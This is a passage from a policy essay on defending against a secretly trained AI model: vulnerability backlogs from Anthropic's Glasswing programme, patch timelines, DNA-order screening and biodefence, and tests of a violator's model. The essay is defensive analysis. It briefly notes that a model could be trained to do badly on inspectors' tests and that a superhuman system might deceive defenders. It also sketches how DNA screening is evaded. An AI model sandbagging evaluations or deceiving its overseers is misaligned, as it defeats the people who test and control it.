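|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 37,966 |
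| Flaws that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known fix | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known fix | 4,458 |

The last number overstates the danger because it includes false alarms, bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and reports that had just arrived. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. But the company says it hasn't had the capacity to report every flaw it has confirmed, and the unreported ones remain open too.

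*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counts only 217 fixes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), this differs from Anthropic's figure because VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix. Outsiders can't see the repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products, and neither figure includes them.

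VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and suggests that the company exaggerated the danger. But the low number is weak evidence about what attackers would do with a comparable model, because they may not have had one yet.

Fixing security flaws is slow mainly because too few people do it. The team behind OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the internet relies on, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August it was getting about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each takes a day, the monthly work has grown from less than half of one person's time to more than three people's. Many projects have fewer than three people, and Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*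 describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

False alarms also take up software maintainers' time. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because the reports didn't describe vulnerabilities.

Companies can repair their own code faster. Anthropic says its business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

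A single flaw can easily be fixed within the adaptation window. In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks, though this probably leaves out flaws that nobody had fixed yet. With another two weeks for checking and the customary 45 days for users to install the fix, the whole process takes about two and a half months. That is shorter than the four to seven months it takes for similar hacking ability to reach open models.

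Anthropic's count of fixes rose from 421 in early September to 629 on 2 November, or about 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog of 4,458 reported flaws with no known fix, and almost two years even if half of them didn't matter. If open models trailed the leading models by the usual interval, one was due to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November.

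Extra staff would therefore probably help more than a model that is better at finding flaws. In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a programme to collect reports of flaws and coordinate repairs, and several industry coalitions have promised to help maintainers. Anthropic is offering $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for the model's work, but somebody still has to check that a fix doesn't break anything else.

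### Installing fixes and replacing old systems

A software fix protects only the computers that have it installed. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to disable more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Releasing a fix can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. A capable model could make this comparison very quickly.

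If half of the vulnerable machines install a fix each month, about 6% are still vulnerable after four months, or about six million devices if the software runs on 100 million. Automatic updates speed this up, but hospitals and power companies often test updates first because a faulty one could stop their equipment.

Some devices will never get a fix, because the manufacturer has closed or the device can't accept updates. If a power company had 5,000 such controllers and could replace 20 a week without interrupting the supply, replacing them all would take almost five years. In the meantime, it can disconnect them from the internet, require a second proof of identity from anyone who logs in, and keep detailed records of network activity. The same precautions help protect devices whose fix arrives late.

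A power company also has to prepare for an attack that succeeds. Its engineers can practise restarting the grid and keep copies of the control software where an intruder can't reach them. Spare parts are harder to get at short notice, since a large transformer can take two years or more to arrive.

### Defending against an engineered disease

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A novice with such a model might still fail in the laboratory for lack of practical skill. But in 2025 Toner already thought the adaptation window had opened for models that help novices make known pathogens.

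One way to prevent an attack is to screen DNA orders. When a laboratory orders DNA, the company that makes it compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, checks who the customer is and refuses suspicious orders. An attacker can try to get around this by splitting the order between several companies or finding one that doesn't screen.

AI can also disguise an order for dangerous DNA. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported using AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that the DNA encoding them looked less like the known versions. Many of the designs got past screening software. The software's makers updated it before the researchers published, but the new versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

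Updating the screening software is much faster than making everyone use it. American rules from 2024 required researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, the Trump administration ordered officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, the United States had no law requiring every supplier to screen. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, but the proposal cannot become law until the European Parliament and the member states agree.

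If an attack happens anyway, surveillance can reveal it earlier. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, without knowing which disease to expect. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means finding it when about 100 people are infected instead of 3,200. Setting up such a network takes at least months, and it needs funding even when there is no outbreak.

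Protective equipment also works against unfamiliar diseases. Giving reusable respirators to 10 million essential workers would cost $300 million at $30 each. A supplier making 50,000 a day would need 200 days to fill the order, so a country would have to place it before an outbreak. During an outbreak, other countries would be ordering respirators too.

Vaccines take longer, because scientists usually have to know the disease before they can design one. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine 65 days after that, and Britain approved a vaccine 326 days after the sequence was published. By the end of 2021, only about half the world's population had received a full initial course. An international initiative aims to cut the time to a usable vaccine to 100 days. Toner also suggests investing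 in treatments that work against many viruses and in factories that can quickly increase production. Governments can do both before they know what the threat will be.

### When the attacker has the better model

After a violation, the attacker has the model before defenders do, unlike in the restricted release of Mythos, where defenders got it first. In the eight-month example, other countries notice the project in month six and the owner begins large-scale use in month eleven, so they have at most five months to prepare for that use. A first small attack could come much sooner. These countries may have longer before criminals get a similar model, because under a ban few others can train one.

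Society also doesn't know what to prepare for. None of the national security leaders and experts interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would change security. *AI and International Security* connects the uncertainty about AI-assisted attacks with the need for resilience and redundancy. A hospital with its own generator can keep working after a blackout even if nobody foresaw how the attacker would cause it.

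Defenders may have to use a weaker model to look for flaws. The MIRI draft would at least let them keep using models from before the agreement, and they would have far more chips than the violator. If a lawful model has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt, 45 independent attempts raise the chance to 90%. But if it can't recognise that kind of flaw, more attempts don't help. The attacker also needs only one flaw that the defenders missed.

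Intelligence services could help by sharing what they learn about the hidden model, but they may be reluctant because a detailed warning could expose an informant. They could instead send any software flaws they learn about to maintainers as ordinary reports, without naming the source. A programme such as Gold Eagle might be a good channel, because one more report among thousands wouldn't attract attention.

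An intelligence service might also want to prove later that it had the evidence before an attack. It could use a method described in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). For each flaw it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a short code calculated from the full description, much like the codes that protect a training log. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can check that the two match. For an intelligence service, a match would show that the evidence hadn't changed since the code was published, but not that the evidence was true.

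If the owner admits to having the model, other countries could offer to ease sanctions in return for supervised tests. Scher and Thiergart suggest running them on protected hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved, so that testers can test the model without obtaining its weights. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state and that the science of testing is at an early stage. The owner could also submit a weaker model, or train the real one to do badly on the tests. Inspectors could compare the weights in the test with those on the owner's known chips, but that wouldn't reveal a second model on hidden chips.

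The best preparation would be to give defenders a model of equal strength. If governments choose a matching response, they could reserve the new model for finding flaws and developing treatments. If the owner surrenders a copy, governments could use it for the same purposes before erasing it. Either way, they would have to decide who gets access. A power company could make good use of the model, but every additional user gives thieves another opportunity to steal it. Anthropic tries to reduce this risk by letting defenders use Mythos 5's capabilities through a security product, without giving people who might misuse the model direct access to it.

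### Systems far beyond human ability

All these preparations depend on defenders being able to roughly foresee what an attacker might do. A system far beyond human ability might find kinds of attack that nobody has imagined, deceive the people in charge of the defences, or change its plans faster than they could respond. A club chess player can study for months and still lose every game to the best chess program, even though both sides know the rules.

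Toner accepts much of this. She limits her argument to misuse by people, because humanity has long experience with people misusing powerful tools but none with machines smarter than humans. Even for misuse, she isn't optimistic if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

Most violations would produce models much weaker than the leading ones. A secret model trained with 2×10^24 operations would break the MIRI limit but use only half as much computing as DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can already download. A project that ran 10,000 hidden chips for most of a year would still use only a fifth of the computing in the largest known training run. Better training methods could make these models stronger than expected from the computing used, but defences against the best models of 2026 would probably still stop many attacks that use them.

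Some defences might slow down even a much stronger system, because they don't depend on outwitting it. A respirator filters particles from the air no matter who designed the virus, and nobody can hack a valve that opens only by hand. The system could still persuade or trick somebody into opening the valve.

| Threat | What preparation can achieve |
|---|---|
| Criminals or extremists with a copied model | A lot, if defences are ready before the model spreads |
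| Hacking by the state that owns the model | Fewer successful attacks and faster recovery |
| An engineered disease | Fewer infections, although a vaccine would probably miss the first wave |
| Secret weapons research or intelligence analysis | Little until the owner uses the results |
| A system far beyond human ability | Perhaps some delay, but no protection anyone could rely on |

The reply is weakest when a modest violation leads to something much larger. A secret model that is at first only good at hacking might later help its owner train a system far beyond human ability, and better software and more respirators wouldn't prevent that.
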